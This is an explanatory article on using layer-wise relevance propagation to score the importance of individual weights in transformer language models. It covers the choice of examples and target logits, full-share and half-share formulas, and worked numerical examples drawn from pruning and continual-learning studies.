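# Using relevance propagation to locate task-specific parameters in large language models

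## What it means to score a parameter's importance

A large language model continues text by computing a score for every possible next word or piece of a word, picking one, and repeating. These scores depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. A small model such as Llama-3.2-3B has about three billion parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions. Engineers don't assign a function to individual parameters, and the model file doesn't record which ones a translation or a line of code depended on.

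Importance scoring gives each parameter a number for how much it matters to the result when the model runs on examples of a chosen task. An engineer who needs a smaller model can delete the lowest-scoring parameters, and one who is teaching the model something new can freeze the highest-scoring ones to preserve an old skill. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one way to compute these scores. It divides one of the model's output values backward through the network, layer by layer, until every part has a share.

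### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and sends these vectors through a stack of blocks with the same design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts behind a model's behaviour, describe the path through the stack as a residual stream. Each block adds something to the vectors and erases nothing. If $x$ stands for the vectors that enter a block, then

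$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The "$x\,+$" in each equation is the residual connection. It makes the final vector a sum of everything the blocks have added, so the vector can be divided into shares.

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices:

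$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x) = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O.$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ turn each token's vector into a query and a key, two shorter vectors of length $d$. The product of a query and a key measures how well their tokens match, and the softmax converts each row of these scores into positive weights that add up to one. A mask, left out here, blocks tokens that come later in the text. The value matrix $W_V$ produces the content that moves between tokens, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of this content back to the width of the residual stream.

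The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each token separately: $\text{FFN}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. The first matrix expands the token's vector into a much wider one, the non-linear function $\sigma$ transforms each entry, and the second matrix shrinks the result back to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the activations of the block's neurons. Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate on this vector.

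The remaining part of the block is normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their equations for simplicity, as much work of this kind does. A method that works backward from the output, dividing it into shares, can't omit normalisation as easily because the shares have to pass through it.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final vectors by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit at the last position is the predicted next token. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) start from that highest logit when they score parameters with LRP.

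The forward pass computes the logits from the text. A backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse, using activations stored during the forward pass. In training, it computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss (the model's prediction error) changes when that parameter changes slightly. Scoring billions of weights is practical only because a single backward pass gives this rate for all of them at once. LRP also works backward through the model, but it propagates relevance instead of gradients. In both cases, a weight's score has to add up many small effects, because the same matrix multiplies the vector of every token in the text.

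### Four senses of "important"

If a unit adds two inputs, one with value 2 and weight 3 and the other with value 10 and weight 0.1, its output is 6 + 1 = 7. The weight of 3 accounts for six sevenths of that output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP, used "relevance" to mean importance in this sense, as contribution to the output. A negative contribution counts as evidence against the output.

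Raising the weight of 3 by 0.01 moves the output by 0.02, while raising the weight of 0.1 by the same amount moves it by 0.1, so the small weight is five times as important in the sense of sensitivity. Raising each weight by one percent of its own value reverses the order, because the output then moves by 0.06 for the weight of 3 and by 0.01 for the weight of 0.1. Sensitivity therefore depends on what counts as a small change. More generally, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) prove in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that multiplying a weight by its gradient gives the sensitivity to relative changes, while the gradient alone gives the sensitivity to absolute ones.

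Importance as removal is the damage done by setting the weight to zero. In the toy unit it agrees with contribution, because deleting the weights one at a time lowers the output by 6 and 1. This agreement depends on the unit being a plain sum. Suppose a different unit's output is capped at 1, and each of its two weighted inputs is worth 1. Each weight supplies half of the total input, so a proportional division credits it with half of the output. But deleting or slightly changing either weight has no effect, because the other still brings the output to 1. The output falls to zero only if both weights are deleted.

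Trained networks have a good deal of this spare capacity. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) switched off 38 of the 48 attention heads in the encoder of an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. They kept training the encoder as they switched off the heads, so the remaining heads may have learned to do some of the lost work.

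A weight's size, the simplest measure of its importance, does badly on real models. In *ECQx*, Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021) plotted weights against their LRP relevance in a small network that recognises spoken commands. They found large weights with little relevance and small or medium ones with a lot of it, especially near the input. Removing weights by size can also severely damage a language model. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) deleted half the weights in every matrix row of Llama-3-8B. Deleting the smallest weights raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) from 6.13 to 206.82, while deleting those with the lowest relevance raised it to 9.82. This is strong evidence against using size, but it only weakly supports LRP, because a score called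 Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of its inputs and takes less compute than LRP, reached 9.86 on the same model and kept slightly more accuracy across a set of other tasks.

Removing weights can also do far more damage than their number suggests. Datta and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-3.2-3B by weight times gradient and set about 1,500 of them to zero, one in every two million. Scores fell to nearly zero on most of their tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. In the examples they print, models that lost the same number of weights, chosen by size alone or by gradient alone, still wrote fluent and correct solutions. Their theorems cover small relative changes, and deletion is a change of 100 percent, so only the experiment supports the finding of collapse.

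None of this shows that the 1,500 weights have anything to do with mathematics. After similar treatment, another model, Qwen3-4B, answered a word problem about a boy named Greg by repeatedly outputting "Greg". A model in that state would score zero on any task, not just arithmetic. A fourth sense of importance is therefore specificity, which is whether a parameter matters more for this task than for others. Locating a task's parameters requires measuring specificity, and that can't be done with a single task.

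In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) test removal and specificity together. They looked for neurons in Llama-2-7B that serve one language, choosing them by how LRP relevance was distributed over examples in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Then they silenced each set and tested the model in each language. An older method picks neurons by how often they are active in a language. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons it picked did not lower accuracy on the Vietnamese test, which went from 0.372 to 0.383, so neurons that are often active in a language are evidently not always needed for it. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by relevance lowered accuracy to 0.223, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing on a four-option test.

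The same deletion lowered the English score from 0.458 to 0.352 and the Chinese score from 0.347 to 0.282. The Vietnamese neurons therefore mattered most for Vietnamese but also a great deal for English and Chinese, which Le and Li acknowledge by calling them selective but not exclusive. Their Chinese set clearly failed, because silencing it lowered the Vietnamese score more (by 0.038) than the Chinese score (by 0.016). On their own measure of selectivity, it also did worse than a random set of the same size (0.078 against 0.153), although they report beating random choice in every setting.

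Hatefi and colleagues build the comparison into the score. To find the parts responsible for toxic replies, they compute relevance once on ordinary text and once on prompts that provoke such replies, then take the difference. Removing the 100 neurons that stood out most, about 0.3 percent of the neurons in the layers they searched, made a small model's replies less toxic on average without worsening its perplexity on ordinary text.

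### Dividing the output backward

LRP measures how much each part of a network contributes to one output value. It starts from that value, say a logit of 12, and divides it among the terms that the last layer summed to compute it, in proportion to their size. Each neuron behind those terms then divides its share among its own inputs in the same way, and this continues back to the input. The shares in each layer add up to the original 12. Becking and colleagues compare this property, called conservation, to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, by which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

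Each term in these sums is an activation multiplied by a weight. Crediting a term's share to the activation gives a relevance score for a neuron. Becking and colleagues point out that one can equally well credit the share to the weight, which turns a method for explaining predictions into one for scoring parameters.

Conservation alone does not determine how relevance should be divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves relevance but is misleading, because it assigns every input a share with the same sign as the output. If a model labels a picture "cat", this rule would count every pixel as evidence for the cat, including pixels that are evidence against it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm. Several rules satisfy these constraints but yield different scores, so users of the method must choose among them.

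Some writers call LRP gradient-free, which is accurate in the sense that it computes shares of relevance from stored activations and weights, without the derivative of any loss. Bach and colleagues note that dividing relevance this way works even for neurons whose activation function has no derivative. LRP can still be implemented with standard gradient software, which already computes most of what it needs, because the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to a weight is the activation that weight multiplies. Both Becking's group and Hatefi's run LRP as an ordinary backward pass with altered gradients.

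### From pixels to single weights

Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015 as a way to show which pixels contributed to an image classifier's decision. By 2017 *What is relevant in a text document?* had applied it to text, giving each input a score that showed whether it was evidence for or against a category. In 2019 Voita and colleagues extended LRP from inputs to the model's own parts, ranking attention heads by their contribution to the top logit. A few heads in each layer ranked far above the others. They used learned on-off gates, not this ranking, to choose which heads to prune. The gates mostly spared heads with clear positional or grammatical roles, many of which LRP had also ranked high. In the same year Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used relevance to choose what to prune from image networks. It outperformed weight size, gradients and a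 first-order estimate of the loss most clearly when they did no retraining afterwards. In 2021 Becking and colleagues applied relevance to single weights, using it to decide which ones should not be rounded to zero when they compressed small networks to between two and five bits per weight.

LRP was difficult to apply to transformers for some years because its standard rules do not fit the softmax, the multiplication of queries by keys, or normalisation. Attempts from 2017 onward gave unstable numbers or explanations that matched the model's behaviour poorly. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for these operations that need roughly as much computation as one backward pass, and most later LRP work on language models builds on them. Some of that work still scores inputs. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference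 Time* (2026) uses the rules to trace a prediction to individual tokens. In June 2025, Hatefi and colleagues combined AttnLRP with Becking's method of scoring parameters. They scored the individual weights of Llama and OPT models to shrink the models and remove unwanted behaviour. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published formulas for scoring the attention and feed-forward matrices of a block. Becking and Hatefi had already used LRP to score parameters, although Liu and colleagues write that earlier LRP work had not. Liu and colleagues' contribution is to use the scores to reduce the training updates of weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so that a model can learn a new task and forget less of the old ones.

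## Choosing the examples and the output to explain

An importance map describes one model, one set of examples and one chosen output number. Changing any of these changes the scores, even when the propagation rules stay the same. Activation patching, a related technique, copies internal activations from a run on one text into a run on another and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that the results similarly hold only for the kind of prompts the researcher used. "These weights do arithmetic" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a specific model, set of arithmetic problems and output.

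### The predicted token, a difference or the loss

Liu and colleagues start from the logit of the predicted token, which is available for any text because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. But a logit means little by itself, because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities depends only on the differences between them. Adding 1 to every logit, for example, changes no prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to all of a classifier's logits also leaves its probabilities and loss unchanged, but can change the gradient of a single logit arbitrarily. This result concerns gradients with respect to the input, but relevance has the same problem, because a weight's score includes whatever the weight adds to every logit, even though that has no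 effect on the prediction.

Take the text "Anna and Tom went to the café. Tom passed the menu to". The next word should be "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives something, and that person is the one mentioned only once. Suppose the model has just three candidate words, and three weights supply everything in their logits:

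| | "Anna" | "Tom" | "the" | "Anna" minus "Tom" | Rise in loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Weight C | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 8 | 3 | |

Explaining the logit of "Anna" gives weight A 8 of the 13 units of relevance, although deleting A would change no probability. Weight C, the only one that separates Anna from Tom, gets the least, 2 units. Explaining the difference between the two names' logits gives all the relevance to C. Explaining the loss, here the negative log probability of "Anna", also gives A no relevance, but it gives B some, because without B the model would be more likely to continue with "the".

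B is essential if the task is to produce a name at all, but it is background if the task is to work out who gets the menu. Subtracting the logit of "the" instead of "Tom" would give B a score of 3 and C a score of 2, so the choice of wrong token partly defines the task.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference, because it cancels whatever promotes both answers. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when measures disagree, but they warn that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell. In the table, one of C's three units comes from lowering the logit for "Tom". This is easy to check with LRP because the usual rules are linear in the relevance they pass back, so the scores for the difference are the scores for the correct answer's logit minus the scores for the wrong answer's.

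Some tasks have an obvious wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted from that of the right one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used LRP to explain why a model prefers a singular verb to a plural one, or the reverse, so the logit of the other verb form can always be subtracted. On open-ended tasks, an answer to subtract is much harder to find. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explained mistakes on standard benchmarks by subtracting the logit of a correct token from that of the wrong token the model had produced. Four language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The replacement token then had to put the model back on a correct path. Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference above 1, partly because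 running a model at lower numerical precision can shift the difference by about 0.5. They found usable pairs for 41 percent of the failures in mathematics and only 17 to 21 percent on the other three benchmarks, so a map built from these pairs describes only the minority of cases in which a single token decides the outcome.

The loss takes all the candidate tokens into account, so it doesn't require choosing a wrong token. Its main weakness is saturation. Once the model is nearly certain of the right token, the loss is close to zero and small changes barely move it. A loss near zero also leaves LRP almost no relevance to distribute. Probabilities saturate too, and they can hide parts of the model that push against the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the fact's subject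 looked considerably more important when they measured probability instead of logit difference.

### Which tokens to score

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows that importance rankings can depend heavily on where in the text the scoring starts. The experiments used four small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Mishra replaced the output of each attention head in turn with its average and measured how much the loss rose. On the final answer tokens, the loss before any change was only 0.00009 to 0.0036, because the written reasoning already contains the answer and the model just has to copy it. Mishra then deleted the lowest-ranked heads, about one in eight, from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when the ranking came from the answer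 tokens than when it came from the reasoning tokens. Results on two larger models varied too much to show which ranking was better.

Saturation can't fully explain the poor ranking. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning removed from the text, which made them hard to predict again, and the ranking was just as poor (27.6 and 35.9 points behind). Apparently the heads that matter for reasoning are active while the model is writing the reasoning, and a score that starts at the answer largely misses them. Mishra measured the effect of disabling heads, not relevance, but using LRP also requires choosing which output tokens to start from. Liu and colleagues start from one next-token logit, which may be enough for a one-word answer, but two of their tasks are summarising meetings and completing code, where the first token reflects little of what the task requires.

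### Building the reference sets

Hatefi and colleagues give each weight $w$ the plain average of its relevance over $n$ reference examples:

$$\bar{R}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_w(x_i).$$

Averaging relevance scores across examples evens out what differs between them and keeps what they share. But examples of a task always share more than the task itself. A hundred English word problems about shopping all use English, contain digits and end with a question, so the weights that handle these features will score highly alongside any that add numbers.

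For compression, Hatefi and colleagues used varied text because the aim is to keep whatever the model generally needs. They drew 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web text, and repeated the draw with three random seeds. For indirect object identification, they generated six sets of 128 sentences like the one about Anna and Tom and used them to score OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. With generated sentences, researchers can hold almost everything constant except the names, and they know the right and wrong answers in advance.

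Their other two sets target behaviour they wanted to remove. For toxicity, they kept 93 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to provoke offensive replies. The model's reply to each scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, an automatic rater of toxicity. For repetition, they asked ChatGPT to write prompts that lead to repetitive text and kept 53 for which fewer than half of the tokens in the model's reply were distinct. Because the selection depends on how one model replied, a different model would need its own sets.

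The repetition prompts include "Happiness can be found in", but also "No, no, no" and "Repeat this forever:". A model that answers either of the last two by repeating itself is arguably continuing the text correctly, so weights that score highly on these prompts could support copying or following instructions as much as any fault. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a behaviour reliably requires examples that isolate it from the model's ordinary abilities, and they leave how to construct such sets to future work.

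### How many examples, and how long

Hatefi and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on TinyLlama, a small Llama-type model. They scored its weights on reference sets of different sizes, deleted the lowest-scoring half of the weights in each matrix row and measured perplexity. LRP results were unstable with few examples. Perplexity was 11.85 with 128 examples and fell to 11.35 with 8,192. Wanda, which takes less compute, reached 11.52 with 128 examples and needed fewer of them to give steady results. Its standard software ran out of memory above 1,024 examples, so LRP's lead at 8,192 is over a Wanda result from a smaller sample.

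The distribution of Wanda's scores also looked much the same whether Hatefi and colleagues used one passage or 128, while the distribution of LRP's scores varied noticeably. This is probably because the typical size of a weight's input changes little from passage to passage, whereas relevance also depends on what the model is predicting.

More examples take more time. Hatefi and colleagues report about 5 seconds for each 2,048-token passage on TinyLlama, or roughly 11 minutes for 128 passages and 11 hours for 8,192. Longer examples mainly take more memory, because the backward pass needs the stored activations of every token. A 2,048-token passage took about 60 gigabytes for LRP, compared with 5 for Wanda. Short prompts need far less memory, but they only exercise the model's behavior on short prompts.

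Perplexity after pruning can be steady even when the individual scores aren't, because deleting many different sets of weights can damage a model equally. It is more direct to split the examples in half, score the weights on each half and compare the two rankings. Mishra did this for the effects of disabling neurons in one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, which is close to chance, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. These figures may not carry over to relevance scores or to single weights, but the check works for any score and takes almost no extra computation.

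### Correct answers and fine-tuned models

Liu and colleagues score only examples that the model answers correctly, to get reliable signals. If the model wrongly answers "Tom" and the explanation starts from the predicted token, the scores describe how the model arrived at a mistake. Including such cases in the average would make the map of the task less clear. Arras and colleagues likewise evaluated their explanations only on correct predictions, and Mishra ranked heads on 128 correctly solved problems.

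The filter also has drawbacks. It favours easy examples, so weights that the model needs only for harder ones may get low scores and lose their protection. In multiple-choice tests, it keeps lucky guesses. It also needs a clear distinction between right and wrong answers, which some tasks lack: Liu and colleagues grade summaries, code completions and simplified texts by their similarity to a reference text, so someone has to choose a threshold. An alternative is to start from the correct token's logit, or from the difference between that logit and a wrong token's, whether or not the model chose the correct token. Errors can then stay in the set without changing what the scores explain. The toxic and repetitive prompts don't need a filter for correctness, because Hatefi and colleagues wanted to explain the unwanted reply itself.

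A model that rarely succeeds at a task produces few correct answers to score. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task and score that copy. The resulting map describes the fine-tuned copy, whose weights may differ in importance from those of the original model. When they compared a summarising task with a code task, the most important weights overlapped little between two separately trained copies but more in one model trained on both tasks in turn. Liu and colleagues still use maps from the separate copies to decide which weights to protect in the model that learns the tasks in turn.

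The mismatch could be worse with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by keeping its original weights fixed and learning a small added matrix, the product of two thin ones. Only the entries of the thin matrices change, so only they need protection. But two training runs can produce similar behaviour with quite different thin matrices, so an entry that matters in one run may do something else in the other. Scoring the original model avoids this problem and is the better choice for finding where a released model already holds an ability. Hatefi and colleagues score the original model throughout.

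### Subtracting a general set

Explaining a logit difference removes what two candidate answers have in common. Removing what two tasks have in common takes a second set of examples, as in the difference score of Hatefi and colleagues:

$$\bar{R}^{\,\text{diff}}_w = \bar{R}^{\,\text{general}}_w - \bar{R}^{\,\text{undesired}}_w.$$

They delete the weights with the most negative scores, which are supposed to contribute a lot to toxic replies and little to ordinary text.

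Subtracting a weight's average relevance on toxic prompts from its average on general text doesn't always isolate the weights specific to toxic replies. A weight that averages 5 on general text and 6 on toxic prompts scores −1, while one that averages 0 and 0.9 scores −0.9. The weight scoring −1 is removed first, although it is almost as relevant to general text as to toxic prompts. If the relevance scores keep their signs, a weight that averages −1 on general text and 0 on toxic prompts also scores −1, although it contributes nothing to the toxic replies. Checking the two averages as well as the difference catches both cases.

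The choice of comparison text matters just as much. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, comparing a prompt about the Colosseum's location with the same prompt about the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version picks out those that record the language. General web text differs from task prompts in many such ways at once. For example, the repetition prompts of Hatefi and colleagues are only a few words long, so part of their difference score may reflect length.

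Mishra ranked heads by their importance for reasoning minus their importance for other text. This ranking differed from the ranking by importance for reasoning alone no more than it differed from itself when recomputed on other examples. The two rankings were even closer when the other text was a better match, made by shuffling the written reasoning so that its length and kinds of token stayed the same. For these models, much of what looked specific to reasoning was therefore noise or a mismatch between the texts. This evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of task, and a narrow behaviour such as repetition may be easier to separate than reasoning in general.

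### Keeping the test examples apart

Hatefi and colleagues measured the drop in toxicity on the same 93 prompts they had used to choose which neurons to delete, and the drop in repetition on the same 53 prompts they had used to choose which weights to delete. In the repetition experiment, they selected about 7,000 weights out of more than 20 million. With so many candidates and so few prompts, some weights will score highly because of a particular word or name in those prompts. Deleting these weights changes the replies to those prompts but may do nothing for others, so the measured improvement is probably larger than it would be on new prompts. Other prompts from RealToxicityPrompts would have given a fairer test.

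Their compression experiments do keep the two apart, computing scores on C4 and perplexity on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Mishra took the 128 scoring problems from the training part of a mathematics benchmark and measured accuracy on more than 500 problems from outside it. Generated examples need extra care because a new random seed may change the names in a sentence but not its structure. Testing on sentences with a different structure shows whether the chosen weights matter for the task or only for the template. Tuning the number of weights to delete requires a third set of examples, since tuning it on the test examples makes them part of the selection.

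## Computing a relevance score for each weight

Once the examples and the output are fixed, scoring takes one forward pass and one backward pass per example. Almost all of a transformer's weights belong to matrices that compute weighted sums, so a single rule for weighted sums covers almost all of them.

### The rule for a weighted sum

Unit $j$ of a linear layer computes

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j .$$

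Here $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between input $i$ and unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, which some models leave out. By the time the backward pass reaches this layer, the unit already has a relevance $R_j$ from the layers above it. LRP divides $R_j$ among the terms of the sum in proportion to their values:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

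$R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that input $i$ receives from unit $j$. The total relevance of input $i$ is the sum over all the units it feeds, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$.

Without a bias, relevance is conserved because the terms $a_i w_{ij}$ add up to $z_j$, so the fractions add up to 1 and the shares add up to $R_j$. A bias receives its own share. If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias contributes 1, a unit with a relevance of 4 passes 3 down and the other 1 goes to the bias. Becking and colleagues treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1, so they count its share as conserved even though it goes no further down.

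The total relevance that reaches the model's input usually differs from the starting logit by the amount the biases absorbed. Arras and colleagues suggest checking an implementation by setting every bias to zero and confirming that the relevance of the input tokens adds up to the logit. This check works only if all the other rules conserve relevance, and the softmax rule of Achtibat and colleagues does not.

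The division fails when $z_j$ is zero, so implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad \text{sign}(0) = 1 .$$

Hatefi and colleagues give one millionth as a typical value for the constant. The sign matters because adding a positive constant to a negative $z_j$ moves it towards zero. Achtibat and colleagues released a library, LXT, with their rules. The linear-layer code in its documentation leaves the sign out, so an output of exactly minus one millionth would still cause a division by zero, though this is unlikely to happen often.

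A constant this small prevents division by zero but still allows very large scores. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and adds two terms, 5 and −4.999. Their sum is 0.001, so the shares are 5,000 and −4,999, and an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth hardly changes them. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 reduces them to about 49.5 and −49.5, but these add up to only 0.01, so the constant has absorbed 99 percent of the relevance. However, a unit whose output is close to zero usually contributes little to the layer above, so its relevance is also close to zero and the shares stay moderate.

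### Two ways to credit a weight

Each share is a product of an activation, a weight and the ratio $R_j/z_j$, so it can be credited to the activation or to the weight:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = a_i\left(w_{ij}\frac{R_j}{z_j}\right) = w_{ij}\left(a_i\frac{R_j}{z_j}\right).$$

A weight's score has to combine its shares from every token in the text. Becking and colleagues met the same situation in image networks, which apply one filter at many positions in a picture, and they added up the shares from all positions. For a text with tokens $t = 1, 2, \dots$ the score is

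$$R_{w_{ij}} = \sum_t \frac{a_{ti}\,w_{ij}}{z_{tj}}\,R_{tj} .$$

A weight's shares from different tokens can cancel. For example, a weight with a share of 4 at one token and −4 at another scores zero, although it was active at both.

Hatefi and colleagues use this formula, which can be called full-share, for language models. The weight's score is the whole contribution, and the activation also passes the whole contribution down to the layer below. In a plain stack of layers without biases, each layer's weight scores therefore add up to the starting value, and the scores across ten layers add up to ten times that value.

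Liu and colleagues count the relevance only once. They treat the input and the weight as two factors of a product and give each of them half. For a layer that computes $C = PW + B$, where $P$ has one row of activations per token, their formulas are

$$R(W) = \tfrac12\, W \odot \left[P^\top \frac{R(C)}{C}\right], \qquad R(P) = \tfrac12\, P \odot \left[\frac{R(C)}{C}\,W^\top\right], \qquad R(B) = B \odot \frac{R(C)}{C} .$$

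Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division in $R(C)/C$ is also entry by entry. Multiplying by $P^\top$ sums over the tokens. Without the ½, the formula for $R(W)$ is the full-share score in matrix notation. The bias is assigned its whole share because there is no activation to split it with. In this half-share form, the scores of all the weights and biases plus the relevance left at the input add up to exactly the starting value.

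The factor of one half comes from Achtibat and colleagues, who derived it for products of two activations, such as those inside attention. One of their justifications uses the Shapley value, a game theory concept that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. A product stays at zero until both factors have joined, so each factor gets the credit in half of the orders. Achtibat and colleagues apply this equal split only where both factors depend on the text. For a linear layer, whose weights are the same for every text, they pass the full relevance to the activations. Liu and colleagues extended the equal split to weights.

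### A network worked by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to score both ways. The inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The hidden units apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - h_2 = 2 .$$

The output starts with a relevance of 2, the sum of its two terms, 3 and −1. In the full-share form, the weight from $h_1$ therefore scores 3 and the weight from $h_2$ scores −1. Each hidden unit receives the same relevance as its weight. The ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

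The unit $h_1$ then divides its relevance of 3 between terms of 1 and 2, which gives scores of 1 and 2. The unit $h_2$ divides its relevance of −1 between terms of 2 and −1. These terms are 200 percent and −100 percent of their sum, so the scores are −2 and 1. The four scores add up to 2, as do the relevances of the inputs, which are −1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

In the half-share form, the output weights score 1.5 and −0.5, and the hidden units receive only 1.5 and −0.5. Half of the hidden units' relevance goes to the first-layer weights, which score 0.25, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25. The inputs receive the other half, as −0.25 and 0.75. Relevance sums to 1 over the output weights, 0.5 over the first-layer weights and 0.5 over the inputs, for a total of 2.

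| Weight | Value | Full-share score | Half-share score | Change in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ to output | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −3 |
| $h_2$ to output | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |

A negative score means that the weight's contribution lowered the output being explained. The score's sign can differ from the weight's sign. The weight from $x_1$ to $h_2$ is positive, but its score is −2 because it raises $h_2$, which is subtracted in the output. The weight from $x_2$ to $h_2$ is negative, but its score is positive because it lowers $h_2$.

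In five of the six rows, the full-share score equals the amount the output would fall if the weight were zero. The exception is the weight from $x_1$ to $h_2$. Its score is −2, but setting it to zero would raise the output by only 1, because the sum in $h_2$ would drop to −1 and the ReLU would set it to zero.

Anyone ranking weights has to decide how to treat negative scores. When Hatefi and colleagues compress a model, they rank scores by absolute size, so a weight with a score of −2 is kept longer than one with a score of 1. Sorting the signed scores from lowest to highest would delete the −2 weight first. Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero before they decide which weights to protect, so weights that mainly lower the predicted token's logit get no protection. This choice is questionable for a skill that depends on suppressing a plausible but wrong answer.

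### Through a transformer block

A transformer needs the same rule many times, plus a few rules for the operations that aren't weighted sums. Liu and colleagues write a block as

$$f = \text{MHA}(\text{LN}(H)), \qquad g = \text{LN}(H + f), \qquad H' = H + f + \text{FFN}(g),$$

where $H$ holds the vectors that enter the block, one row per token, $H'$ holds those that leave it, MHA is attention with all its heads, and LN is normalisation. The backward pass starts at $H'$ and ends at $H$.

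Relevance propagation starts from the predicted token's logit. The linear rule spreads this number over the entries of the last block's output, giving each entry the amount it added to the logit. Only the vector at the last position receives relevance at this step, because the model computes the logit from that vector alone. Relevance reaches earlier tokens afterwards, through attention. Liu and colleagues don't score the vocabulary matrix that produces the logits, so the last block receives the whole logit as relevance.

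Starting from the logit also makes examples count unequally in an average, because a logit of 20 distributes twice as much relevance as a logit of 10. Becking and colleagues avoided this by starting every example from 1 when they compared weights with their relevance.

Because of the residual connection, the output $H'$ is the sum of $H$, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Liu and colleagues state that the relevances of these three terms add up to $R(H')$, but not how large each one is. The linear rule gives a natural way to divide the relevance, since addition is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1. Each term then receives relevance in proportion to its value. For example, if an entry of 10 is the sum of 8 from $H$, 3 from attention and −1 from the feed-forward network, and its relevance is 5, the shares are 4, 1.5 and −0.5.

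*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) instead divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the terms. With terms of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, the linear rule gives 3 and −1, while the absolute rule gives 1.5 and 0.5. The scores stay smaller, but a term that lowered the sum now appears to have raised it.

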